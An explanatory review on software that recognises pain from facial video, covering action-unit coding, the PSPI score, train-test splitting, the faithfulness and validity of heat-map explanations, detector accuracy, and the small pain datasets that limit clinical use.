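# Interpretable pain recognition from facial expressions: how small labelled video datasets limit explanations in clinical use

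## What facial pain recognition is for and what an explanation of it claims

Facial pain recognition uses software to judge, from pictures or video of a face, whether a person is in pain and how severe the pain is. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2006, soon after programs had become good at finding faces in images. No instrument measures pain directly, so clinicians ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 or mark a point on a line, and judge every other method against that report. *Automatic Detection of Pain from Facial Expressions* (Hassan, Seuß and colleagues, 2019) lists critical illness, narcotic medication, cognitive impairment and infancy as reasons some patients cannot give one.

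The software often does well on its own test data. Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, reviewed 25 studies in adults and found accuracies from about 70% to above 90%, along with frequent concerns about small datasets and a lack of testing on patients outside those datasets. A nurse who reads "pain: likely" on a screen will still want to know why, and some methods offer an explanation, such as a picture of the face with the brow coloured red. The software's accuracy does not establish how good that explanation is.

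### Who needs observed pain assessment

People with advanced dementia are the largest concern. Nursing homes in the United States must complete a federal assessment, the Minimum Data Set, in which staff ask residents to recall their pain over the past five days. In *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026) studied 156 residents of seven Maryland homes. Staff recorded pain in 13% of the residents they questioned. Research evaluators watched all the residents during an activity such as bathing or walking and recorded pain in 27%. The federal guidelines call for observation when cognitive impairment is moderate to severe, but staff had observed only 14 of the 66 residents with that level of impairment.

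The evaluators used PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia), a scale on which an observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person accepts comfort. The gap between 13% and 27% is less certain than it looks. Resnick and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as pain, whereas *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* sets the threshold for probable pain at 2 and treats a 1 as a warning sign. Movement can also cause pain that a resident would not have at rest. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and this is the basic difficulty with this group of patients. *A systematic review of prevalence of pain in nursing home residents* (Helvik, Bergh and Tevik, 2023) found estimates from 8.6% to 79.6% across 25 studies. In one of those studies, 24% of the 42 residents reported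 pain at that moment, while staff put the figure at 43% and relatives at 57%.

Intensive-care patients who cannot report their pain are usually sedated or have a breathing tube. *Metric Anatomy of Pain* puts their share at up to 70% of intensive-care patients. *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* (Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues, 2026) describes the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, which nurses can use for these patients. A relaxed face scores 0, a tense face with a lowered brow scores 1, and a full grimace with tightly shut eyes scores 2. Body movement, muscle tension and either breathing against the ventilator or vocal sounds each add 0 to 2 points, and a total of 3 or more out of 8 indicates pain.

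Heavy sedation can hide all of these signs. *Applicability, Validity, and Reliability of the Japanese Version* reports very low scores on a similar scale for deeply sedated, ventilated children during painful procedures. Video of such a child would lack the signs a nurse looks for, so more training data would not solve the problem.

Newborns cannot say when they are in pain. *The effect of the simulated intrauterine sound on behavioral and physiological indices* describes the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale, which covers facial expression, crying, breathing, arm movement, leg movement and state of consciousness. A total above 3 out of 7 indicates pain.

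All of these scales include the face, and all require a person to observe the patient. Hassan and colleagues cite studies in which nursing staff underestimated pain, and they point out that nobody can watch a patient continuously. A camera could, but facial expressions can also be misread. Resnick and colleagues note that ordinary wrinkling or Parkinson's disease can produce what looks like a sign of pain, and that staff who do not know a resident's usual behaviour have trouble telling the difference.

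### Action units: a vocabulary for the face

Researchers need a more precise description of a facial expression than "grimace". In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes any expression using 44 numbered movements called action units (AUs). A trained coder notes which units appear in a recording and grades the strength of most of them from 1 (a trace) to 5 (as strong as possible), with 0 for absent.

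Only a handful of facial action units are consistently linked to pain. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, summarise a review of 37 studies that compared faces in painful and painless conditions. In pain, the brow lowers (AU4); the cheeks rise (AU6) or the eyelids tighten (AU7); the nose wrinkles (AU9) or the upper lip lifts (AU10); and the mouth opens, from parted lips to a wide stretch (AU25, AU26 and AU27). In patients with clinical pain, as opposed to laboratory volunteers, closing the eyes (AU43) also distinguishes the two conditions. The same movements appeared in people with and without cognitive impairment, and newborns show close equivalents.

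That finding is about groups. Hassan and colleagues stress that there is no single pain face, since most people show only part of the set, in varying combinations. Studies that sorted expressions by similarity found several recurring patterns, such as narrowed eyes with either a furrowed brow or an open mouth, and some people stay stoic and show almost nothing. A lowered brow may therefore be the telling sign in one patient and never appear in another.

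Manual coding is far too slow for a ward, which is one reason researchers want software to do it.

### One clip through two kinds of system

A five-second clip, 150 frames long, might show a carer lifting the arm of a woman with dementia. Her brow drops, her eyelids tighten and her lips part.

A one-step system estimates pain directly from video. It finds the patient's face, crops the frames and passes the pixel values through a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The network outputs a single score, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the values calculated along the way has a name that a nurse would recognise. Explaining the score therefore requires a second method, typically one that produces a heat map, an image that marks the regions that counted towards the output. Most of the systems that Hassan and colleagues surveyed work this way,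 as does *ReFace* (2026), which rearranges the parts of the face before the network processes them.

In a two-step system, a detector first turns the clip into a list of action units and their intensities: AU4 at 3, AU7 at 2, AU25 at 1, and the rest at 0. A second stage then estimates pain from the list alone, using either a fixed formula such as the PSPI score, which adds up the intensities of pain-related units, or another trained model. The list is already a kind of explanation, and a nurse can compare it with the woman's face.

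Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, prefer two-step systems for this transparency, but their own experiment shows that the first step can be unreliable. They ran FaceReader 7, a commercial action-unit detector, on 400 clips of 40 adults exposed to painful heat and compared its output with that of certified human coders. FaceReader detected 36% of the cases of eyelid tightening (AU7) that the coders had marked, although AU7 is one of the most prominent movements in pain. In the imagined clip, then, AU7 could easily be missing from the list. The second step would calculate from the wrong list, and the explanation would give no sign of the error.

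### Training, testing and person-disjoint splits

Both kinds of system learn from examples. Developers collect clips labelled with, for example, a pain score, and during training an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the labels. The developers then run the trained model on clips they held back for testing. Good results on these suggest that the model will work on new clips, but whether it will work on new patients depends on how the developers divided the clips between training and testing.

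*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates this with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, and each contributes ten recordings. If the developers hold back one recording per person for testing, the model scores 100%, because its training data already include each person's speed and diagnosis. If they hold back all of one person's recordings instead, it misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and accuracy falls to about half. The model scored well in the first test by identifying people, having learned almost nothing about the disease.

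This mistake is easy to make with video because neighbouring frames of one face are almost the same picture. The cold-pain experiment in *Experimental Exploration of Objective Human Pain Assessment Using Multimodal Sensing Signals* first divided all video frames at random into five sets, so frames of the same volunteer could appear in both the training and test parts. A person-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all frames of each person in one part. *PainNet* (2025) uses the usual split of this kind for UNBC-McMaster, a dataset of 25 patients with shoulder pain. It divides the patients into five groups ("folds") of five, trains on four folds and tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing.

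Accuracy can be much lower when a model is tested on people it wasn't trained on. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, Rahman (2026) trained networks to detect early Parkinson's disease on several thousand brain-scan images from 40 people. Accuracy was close to 100% when images of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and between 60% and 81% with person-disjoint splits. The test set held only four people, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop is clear. For pain, *Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* cites two results on photographs of newborns, 100% with the same babies in training and testing and 90.2% on unseen babies. The two studies used different algorithms, so the split may not account for the whole gap.

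How the data are split into training and test sets also affects explanations. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of Parkinson's disease models, recommends person-aware splitting as a minimum standard for repeated measurements and warns that explanations inherit the properties of the evaluation design. If a pain model has learned to tell patients apart by a scar or a hairline, an accurate heat map will mark that feature. But if the same patients are in the test set, the model can still score highly, so the problem can't be detected from the score.

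### Faithful, stable and valid

For the woman in the clip, the one-step system outputs 0.8 and the heat map highlights her brow. A nurse could interpret that in any of three ways.

A heat map that highlights the brow could mean that this model, as it now stands, used the pixels around the brow to arrive at 0.8. If that is true, the explanation is *faithful*. Whether it is faithful depends on how the software works, so a heat map can be unfaithful even when it looks sensible. For example, a clinician may accept a heat map that highlights the brow because lowered brows do go with pain, when the output actually depended on the mouth. This is probably the most misleading kind of failure, because the heat map matches what the viewer already believes.

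It could also mean that models of this sort generally rely on the brow in patients like these. That would make the explanation *stable*, meaning that the map for this clip would stay much the same if the model were trained again on other patients from the same population. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a map that hardly changes under small disturbances of the image. Such a map could still move from brow to mouth when the training patients change.

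*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes medical image classifiers whose heat maps shift to other regions after further training, even though their accuracy stays the same. The additional training causes this shift without any change of patients, though the paper cautions that the method of drawing the map may produce some of it.

*Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of people matters. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues trained action-unit detectors on one dataset and changed only which people were in which fold, never putting the same person in both training and test data. For brow lowering, F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, ranged from 0.26 to 0.43. Part of this variation came from differences between the test folds, where the share of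 samples with a lowered brow ranged from about 3% to 9%. The study also measured only detection and did not test explanations. Still, if a brow detector's performance depends this much on how people are assigned to folds, it is not safe to assume that a heat map over the brow would stay the same when the folds change.

Finally, the nurse could take the map to mean that the lowered brow is a sign of this woman's pain. That reading is correct only if the explanation is *valid*, and it may well not be. Perhaps years of frowning have left her brow lowered even when she is comfortable.

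Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better heat maps could not close the gap between faithful and valid explanations. They describe a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers check the model by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect scores on both would leave that question open. The explanation is at most a hypothesis until it has support from outside the chain, for example from established theory or from experiments on the phenomenon.

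Accuracy may be enough for an alarm that only calls a nurse to the bedside. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model gives good reason to believe its predictions, however it works inside. But accuracy is not enough once the nurse acts on the explanation as well as the score, for instance by dismissing an alarm because the map marks a brow that she knows is always furrowed.

Their argument also concerns mechanisms, but the bedside question is only whether a lowered brow is a useful sign of pain, which it can be without causing anything. The 37 studies behind the list of pain-related action units are the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for, and they make the brow a reasonable place to look. But they describe averages, so they can't show whether a woman who always frowns is in pain. Judging that would require knowing what her face looks like when nothing hurts, from earlier video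 or from a carer who has known her long enough.

A red patch on a forehead can therefore be read as a claim about a program, a claim about what such a program would learn from a whole population of patients, and a claim about one woman's pain. The most widely used pain video dataset includes 25 people, and many others include a few dozen. Which of these claims can data from so few people support?

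## Labelling pain in video

A model learns from the labels on its training clips, so the meaning of an explanation depends first on what those labels measure. Pain researchers use four main kinds of label: a score calculated from the patient's facial movements, the strength of the stimulus that caused the pain, the patient's own rating, and an observer's rating. Scores from facial movements are the most detailed and take by far the longest to produce.

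### Coding a clip by hand

A coder needs about 100 hours of training for FACS certification, according to Lautenbacher and colleagues. The coder then goes through each recording with software that stores every code with its time. In *Freeze-like responses to pain in humans and its modulation by social context*, for example, raters could replay each second at a tenth of normal speed.

For each action unit, the coder decides when the movement starts, when it ends and how strong it is. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* notes that the training covers specific criteria for all three decisions. In the imagined clip of the carer lifting a woman's arm, one entry might read "AU4, frames 30 to 95, intensity 3". Eye closure (AU43) has no intensity grades, and in pain research it counts only when the eyes stay shut for more than half a second, which excludes ordinary blinks.

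Researchers often hide the experimental condition from coders, because coders who know it may see the expressions they expect. In *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, coders watched seven-second video segments of people exposed to heat without knowing whether each person had drunk a high dose of alcohol, a low dose or a placebo.

A second coder usually repeats only a small part of the work. The share was 5% of the recordings in *Relationship of 5-HTTLPR Polymorphism with Various Factors of Pain Processing*, a genetic study, and 20% of the clips in *Freeze-like responses*. The researchers then calculate how well the two coders agree:

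agreement = 2 × (units both coders marked) ÷ (units marked by coder A + units marked by coder B)

A validation paper for Noldus' *FaceReader* software gives an example of how to calculate agreement between two coders. One coder marks action units 1, 2, 5, 6 and 12 in an image, and the other marks only 5, 6 and 12. Counting the three shared units once for each coder gives 6 of the 8 marks, so agreement is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, just above the 0.70 required for certification. The genetic study reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.87, and Lautenbacher and colleagues report 0.87.

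These values are good, but the formula compares only which units the coders marked. It does not measure whether they agreed on intensity or on when a movement began and ended, although a pain score for a single frame depends on both.

Agreement can also be much lower outside the laboratory. For *Facial Action Unit Detection on ICU Data for Pain Assessment* (2020), three newly trained annotators marked action units as present or absent in video frames from 13 intensive-care patients. Their mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This isn't directly comparable with 0.87 because kappa, unlike the FACS formula, corrects for chance agreement. Still, a kappa of 0.48 reflects a lot of disagreement about the correct labels, and software can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

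Estimates of how long it takes to label video by hand vary widely. Lautenbacher and colleagues cite up to two hours per minute of video, or 120 times its length, but elsewhere in the same article they give 15 to 20 times. Their own 400 clips total about 33 minutes, which would take a coder 8 to 11 hours at the lower rate and up to 67 hours at the higher one. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, a study of medical students' faces during consultations, reports an even slower rate of about 20 hours for one seven-minute video. Differences in how much the face moves and how finely the coder grades it probably explain some of this spread. Even at 15 times its length, 24 hours of continuous video from one patient would take 360 hours to code, or nine 40-hour weeks.

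Pain datasets are small partly because coding takes so much work. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes other obstacles: care homes too short of staff to take part in research, residents who need a relative or guardian to consent for them, and ethics rules that often forbid reusing videos. Where reuse is forbidden, a team that wants to study a similar question later may have to film and code new patients.

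### From action units to a pain score

The list of coded units still has to become a label. The usual method is the Prkachin and Solomon score (PSPI), which combines six units in one frame:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means the larger of the two values. Brow lowering, the eye region, and the nose and upper lip each contribute 0 to 5 points, and closed eyes contribute 0 or 1, so the highest possible score is 16.

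Suppose a coder grades a frame as AU4 = 3, AU6 = 2, AU7 = 4, AU10 = 2 and AU43 = 1, with no nose wrinkling. The brow adds 3 points. Only the stronger of the two eye movements counts, so the eye region adds 4. The lip adds 2 and the closed eyes add 1. The score is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10.

The score probably uses the larger value in each pair because adding both could count one contraction twice. In the muscle list that Taati and colleagues provide, AU6 and AU7 come from two parts of the ring-shaped muscle around the eye, and AU9 and AU10 both come from muscle that lifts the upper lip.

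The raised cheeks (AU6 = 2) in the worked case are plainly visible but contribute nothing to the PSPI score, which would still be 10 if they relaxed completely or rose to 4. If a two-step system uses PSPI as its second step and lists "raised cheeks" as a reason for the score, its explanation is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to a nurse.

The score also doesn't show which facial movements produced it. A brow at 5 and eyelids at 5, with everything else at rest, also gives 10. The formula omits mouth opening, even though it is one of the movements that reliably accompany pain, so someone who shows pain mainly with a wide-open mouth will get a low score.

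In the clip of the woman with dementia, AU4 was 3, AU7 was 2 and AU25 was 1. PSPI does not count parted lips (AU25), so her score is 5. In *GraphAU-Pain*, Wang, Liu and Gunes (2025) divide the scale into no pain (0), mild pain (1 to 4) and obvious pain (5 or more), which would just place her in the top group. But if her AU4 is always 3, she would score "mild pain" even on a comfortable day. Wang and colleagues note that strong brow lowering can occur without pain. The formula can also give a high score to a face showing disgust, since pain and disgust share several action units.

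### Why the score can fall while the pain continues

PSPI assigns one value to each video frame, but pain changes more slowly than thirty times a second. Othman, Werner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* that the score can rise and fall as facial muscles tense and relax, even while the person feels constant or increasing pain. The score can also be zero when someone is in pain, particularly if the pain is mild.

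Suppose the carer holds the woman's arm up for the whole clip. At frame 60 her brow is at 3 and her eyelids are at 2, so the score is 5. By frame 120 her face has tired a little, her brow has dropped to 1 and her eyelids to 0, and the score is 1, though her shoulder may still hurt just as much. A model trained on these labels learns to give frame 120 a low output, and a heat map that is faithful to the model would mark the nearly smooth brow as the reason. A nurse who took this as a sign that the pain had eased could be wrong.

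A single frame also cannot show whether closed eyes are AU43 (eye closure) or a blink. The two are told apart by whether the eyes stay closed for more than half a second, which is 15 frames at the usual rate of 30 frames per second.

In the UNBC-McMaster shoulder-pain dataset, Wang and colleagues count about 82% of frames at a PSPI of zero, 15% between 1 and 4, and 3% at 5 or above. Many of the zeros must be correct, because the dataset includes movements of the healthy arm as well as the painful one. But some come from patients who reported pain during that same movement or whose faces had briefly gone still, and the frame label doesn't distinguish these cases.

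One remedy is to summarise the whole clip, but the choice of summary can change the explanation. Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit*, filmed 255 older Thai patients with chronic pain for ten seconds each. They coded the faces with OpenFace, a free action-unit detector, and summarised each unit by its average over the clip and by the area under its curve in the 22 frames around its highest point. With averages, the units that differed between mild, moderate and severe pain were AU4, AU7, AU10 and AU25. With the area around the peak, the analysis identified AU23, a tightening of the lips that is not on the usual list of pain movements. For the same patients and detector, an explanation based on averages would have pointed to the brow and eyelids, while one based on the area around the peak would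 have pointed to the lips.

### Stimulus, self-report and observer

Videos can be labelled by stimulus strength, without facial coding. The experimenter sets the temperature of a heating plate or the strength of an electric shock, and that setting becomes the label. BioVid, a widely used dataset of 90 healthy adults exposed to heat, is labelled this way. So is X-ITE, from which Othman and colleagues took 26,454 seven-second clips of 127 adults. The X-ITE team first adjusted the stimuli to each person's sensitivity, then applied heat and electricity at three strengths, 30 times each.

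The label records exactly which stimulus the equipment delivered, but the face often shows no response. *Pain in 3D* (2025) notes that stimulus strength need not match the facial expression or the pain felt. In X-ITE, two human observers tried to tell the six stimuli and the painless condition apart in a tenth of the clips. They did better than chance, but still poorly. The two best automatic models beat them by about 6% and 7%. Othman and colleagues attribute the observers' poor performance to the level of pain that researchers may ethically cause, which often doesn't show on the face.

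The training data for the two best models included extra copies of the clips that a model already recognised with some confidence, on the assumption that these showed a visible reaction. Accuracy improved across the whole test set. This is a sensible way to handle labels that don't match what the video shows, but it gives expressive people more influence on what the model learns. A heat map from such a model describes how expressive people react to the stimulus and may show little about how stoic people react.

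Self-report comes closest to what clinicians want to know. *Painful Data* describes the UNBC-McMaster dataset, in which patients rated their own pain for each movement test. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) lists the scales they used: a visual scale for overall pain, a scale of sensory intensity, and another for how bearable the pain was. *PainNet* uses the overall pain rating as its target. This single number covers the entire video, so nobody knows which frames the patient had in mind. People also use rating scales differently. If one patient calls a sharp twinge a 3 and another calls it a 7, a model trained on their ratings will partly learn how people of different appearance use numbers, and its explanations may reflect this. The larger difficulty is that the people who most need the software cannot rate their own pain, so any model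 trained on self-report has to generalise to them from people who can.

Observers can rate pain in any patient. UNBC-McMaster includes an observer rating from 0 to 5 for each video. For people with dementia, researchers often use PACSLAC-II, a checklist of visible pain behaviours that takes less training and time than FACS. Its reliability may also be more affected by a poor camera position. *Pain Expressions in Dementia* compared trained coders' judgements of physiotherapy examinations filmed from two angles. For FACS-based scores, the correlation between coders was 0.94 in the full view and 0.92 in profile. For PACSLAC-II, agreement measured by kappa was 0.86 in the full view and 0.66 in profile.

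A model trained on observer ratings learns to predict observers' judgements. If observers mistake deep wrinkles for a grimace, the model will learn the same error, and a faithful heat map will mark the wrinkles. Observer scales also make it harder to find outside evidence that a facial movement indicates pain. The review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* lists many links between pain and facial movements, such as nose wrinkling and an open mouth. Some of these links are with self-reported pain, but many are with totals on observer scales like PAINAD. Because PAINAD includes a facial expression item, a face that looks pained automatically raises the total, which guarantees some association between facial movements and the score.

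PSPI labels have the same circularity in a stronger form. The PSPI formula uses only movements around the brow, eyes, nose and upper lip, so any one-step model that learned to predict PSPI well from pixels would produce heat maps highlighting much the same areas. Such maps support the claim that the model works as intended, but they add no evidence that these movements indicate pain. The same maps from a model trained on self-report would be more interesting, because self-report labels are not calculated from facial movements.

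The different labels can disagree badly. In the Thai study, the correlation between patients' ratings of their own pain and the PSPI scores calculated from OpenFace's output was only 0.12. At least two things could have caused this. OpenFace may have coded the faces wrongly, or the faces may not have shown the pain, which is plausible for people with long-standing pain who are sitting still. Measuring how much each contributed would require manual coding of the same clips.

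Gomutbutra and colleagues also had to use two kinds of label in one dataset. Patients who could rate their pain did so, and a research assistant scored the others with PAINAD. "Severe" therefore meant the top of a self-rating scale for some patients and an observer's total for others. Their best classifier reached 58% accuracy over three levels of pain. An explanation of its output would be about either self-reported pain or pain behaviour, depending on whom the patient most resembled in the training data, and a nurse could not tell which.

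### FaceReader against certified coders

If software could code action units as well as people do, most of the manual work would disappear and two-step systems would have a reliable first step. Lautenbacher and colleagues tested whether FaceReader 7, then the market leader, could match human coders.

The 400 five-second clips show 40 healthy adults, half aged 20 to 39 and half 40 to 65. Each person received ten painful stimuli from a heating plate on the lower leg, which warmed to 3°C above that person's pain threshold. The comparison between FaceReader and two certified coders covered the 20 action units that the software can detect. It was fairly lenient because it was based only on which units appeared during a clip, not on their intensity or exact timing.

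Conditions were also favourable. The participants sat still, faced a screen and did not talk. The researchers had picked them from a group of 126, leaving out two kinds of people a ward would include: 17 whose glasses or hair covered part of the face, and 44 whose faces did not respond consistently to the heat.

Averaged over the 20 units, recall was 0.36, precision 0.43 and F1 0.32. FaceReader missed almost two thirds of the movements that the coders had marked, and more than half of those it reported did not match the manual coding. Results for the six PSPI units and two mouth movements varied a good deal:

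| Action unit | Times marked by coders | Times marked by FaceReader | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, brow lowering | 393 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| AU6, cheek raising | 174 | 31 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| AU7, eyelid tightening | 252 | 154 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| AU9, nose wrinkling | 74 | 44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| AU10, upper lip raising | 151 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
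| AU43, eye closure | 56 | 136 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| AU25, lips parting | 195 | 99 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| AU26, jaw dropping | 161 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

FaceReader did best on brow lowering. Eye closure had the highest recall, but only because FaceReader reported it so often, and about four in five of those reports were wrong. Blinks may have caused these errors, though the study did not test this.

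F1 and the coders' agreement formula both divide twice the shared marks by all marks, so the software and the human coders can be roughly compared. The coders' agreement with each other was 0.87, and FaceReader's agreement with them, pooled across all 20 units, was between 0.36 and 0.47. FaceReader's figure is a range because the published recall and precision values do not quite fit the published counts.

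FaceReader did somewhat better on pain-related units than on others, possibly because those units appeared more often in the clips. It was less precise on older faces than on younger ones, but recall and F1 did not differ statistically significantly between the age groups. Nobody in the older group was over 65, so the study can't show how well the software would work on nursing home residents in their eighties.

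The low recall matters more when an explanation depends on several action units at once. For example, a patient may lower her brow and tighten her eyelids. If FaceReader misses the two movements independently, it detects both in 0.63 × 0.36, or about 23%, of such cases. It detects only the lowered brow in 40%, only the tightened eyelids in 13%, and neither in 24%.

The misses are probably not independent, because a faint expression or a turned head would make both movements hard to detect. If misses coincide as much as these recall values allow, the software still finds both units in only 36% of cases, and it finds neither in 37%.

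The woman in the clip has a true PSPI of 5. If FaceReader found only her brow movement, her score would fall to 3 and her pain would be classed as mild instead of obvious. Her score would be 2 if it found only the eyelid movement and 0 if it found neither. This assumes that FaceReader grades intensity correctly whenever it finds a movement, which the study did not test. Because PSPI uses the larger of AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU7 (tightened eyelids), detecting AU6 could in principle make up for a missed eyelid movement, but FaceReader found only 15% of the raised cheeks.

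Lautenbacher and colleagues concluded that such software was at best semi-automatic and that a person still had to check its output. They also pointed out that it makes the wrong kind of error for a screening tool, since it is more likely to miss pain-related movements than to report ones that did not occur. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm at the bedside but may never check on a patient whose pain the software missed.

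### Do newer detectors do better?

Some of the poor result may be specific to FaceReader 7. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems for Analyzing Cross-Domain Facial Expression* (Namba, Sato and colleagues, 2021) compared it with OpenFace and AFAR on videos unrelated to pain. On recordings of conversations, FaceReader's average AUROC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, while the other two programs reached 0.72. On posed expressions, FaceReader scored 0.55, compared with 0.81 for OpenFace and 0.79 for AFAR.

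OpenFace also looks much better on posed pain. Mende-Siedlecki, Qu-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *The Delaware Pain Database*, photographed young adults acting out pain and had a trained coder check OpenFace on 100 of the images. Average recall was 0.825 and precision 0.631. Recall was high partly because OpenFace detects movements so readily. It found a raised upper lip in 86% of the pain images, while the coder found one in 34%. The test was also easy, because the actors were in good light and had been asked to show strong pain. Lautenbacher and colleagues cite a study of OpenFace and another program on genuine pain in older people, where agreement with manual coding was about as poor as in their own results.

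More recent detectors score well on the datasets they were developed on. *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025) reports an average F1 of around 0.7 for leading systems, but notes that it often drops substantially on new kinds of recording. In *A Non-Invasive Approach for Facial Action Unit Extraction*, Bouazizi, Feghoul and colleagues (2025) reached 0.79 for eight main units on BP4D+, a large laboratory dataset of spontaneous expressions, using only the positions of 478 points on the face. Pain detection based on these units was 91.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% when they used all the manually coded units. Errors in the detected units therefore lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, which means that a pain score can be right even when the list of movements offered as its explanation contains mistakes.

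Hinduja and colleagues ran the most direct recent test on unfamiliar patients in pain. They trained a detector on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, UNBC-McMaster. F1 was 0.095 for brow lowering (AU4), 0.419 for cheek raising (AU6), 0.224 for eyelid tightening (AU7) and 0.036 for upper lip raising (AU10). When they held out BP4D, another laboratory dataset, the same method scored 0.549 for AU4 and 0.803 for AU7.

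These figures are not comparable with FaceReader's, though they look worse, because Lautenbacher and colleagues used clips of people selected for visible reactions, whereas most UNBC frames show a face at rest. The brow is lowered (AU4) in only 2.2% of UNBC frames, or 22 in every 1,000. A detector that found 18 of those 22 but also wrongly marked a tenth of the remaining frames would produce 98 false alarms, and its F1 would be only 0.26. Hinduja and colleagues attribute the low scores to this rarity and point to a much better AUROC of 0.837 for AU6. In other words, the detector usually gave higher values to frames with raised cheeks than to frames without them, but the fixed cut-off for "present" did not suit the new data.

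AU4's rarity does not fully explain the detector's low score, though. A program that marked AU4 as present in every frame would score an F1 of 0.043, so the tested detector's 0.095 is only a small improvement on that baseline.

When Wang and colleagues trained their detector directly on the pain dataset, UNBC-McMaster, its average F1 was only 20%. They got better results by starting from a model trained on DISFA, a larger dataset of other expressions, and removing about 90% of the frames with a PSPI of zero, but the detector still performed poorly on nose wrinkling and jaw dropping. DISFA also has labels for two eyebrow movements, AU1 and AU2, that UNBC-McMaster lacks, so they used the DISFA-trained model's predictions as the missing labels. A high score for the new model on those two movements therefore shows only that its predictions match the earlier model's.

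In intensive care, tubes, changing light and turned heads make facial expressions harder to detect. *AI-Enhanced Intensive Care Unit* (2023) reports that detectors trained on controlled recordings were inadequate there. Specialised systems may do better. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, a review, cites an F1 of 0.77 for one in critically ill patients, well above general-purpose tools. That is the most encouraging figure for real patients, but an average F1 can hide large differences between facial action units. In *More than just smiling*, a study of positive emotions, only 10 of the 25 action units that FaceReader coded reached an F1 of 0.65 against manual coding, and the researchers discarded the other 15.

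Newer detectors are therefore clearly better on familiar recordings, but there is little evidence that they code genuine pain reliably in new patients. None of these tests repeats the comparison by Lautenbacher and colleagues with a current detector on the same kind of clips. Choosing a better cut-off for each action unit may close part of the remaining gap, and is much easier than building a better detector. But choosing cut-offs for a particular ward requires video of that ward's patients in which someone has coded the action units by hand.

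## How much independent evidence a pain video dataset holds

UNBC-McMaster, the most widely used pain dataset, contains 48,398 labelled frames of only 25 people. A model can learn a great deal from these frames about how those 25 people look in pain, but a nurse will use it on other patients. How well it works on them depends far more on the number of people in the dataset than on the number of frames.

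### The main datasets

Most of the figures below come from Taati and colleagues and Othman and colleagues. The MIntPAIN row comes from *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour. The AI4Pain clip count comes from *Faces of Experimental Pain* (2024), which describes 12 low-pain clips, 12 high-pain clips and one painless baseline per person. The AI4Pain participants' mean age comes from *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026).

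| Dataset | People | Recordings | Cause of pain | Ages | Labels | Other emotions | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 | 200 videos, 48,398 frames | Moving a sore shoulder | Adults | Action units, PSPI, self-report, observer | No | Public |
| BioVid | 90 | 8,700 clips in part A | Heat | 20–65 | Stimulus | Not in the heat clips | Public |
| X-ITE | 127 | 26,454 clips | Heat, electricity | 18–50 | Stimulus | No | 30 people in a 2025 challenge |
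| AI4Pain | 65 | 25 clips per person | Electricity | Mean 29 | Stimulus | No | Through a challenge |
| MIntPAIN | 20 | 9,366 colour, depth and thermal sequences | Electricity | Adults | Stimulus, self-report | No | Public |
| University of Regina | 102 (95 labelled) | Videos with and without pain | Pain-inducing phase | Means 75.5 and 82.5 | PSPI, PACSLAC-II | No | Not public |
| BP4D | 41 | Several expressions per person | Laboratory task | 18–29 | Action units | Yes | Available to researchers |

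The Regina dataset is the only one here that includes people with severe dementia. They make up 48 of the 95 people whose videos evaluators labelled, and their average age is 82.5. The public datasets are poor substitutes for studying this group, since BioVid has no participants over 65 and X-ITE has none over 50.

BP4D is the only dataset in the table that recorded other emotions alongside pain. A model trained on the pain clips of any other dataset only has to distinguish pain from no pain, so it can score well by detecting any facial movement.

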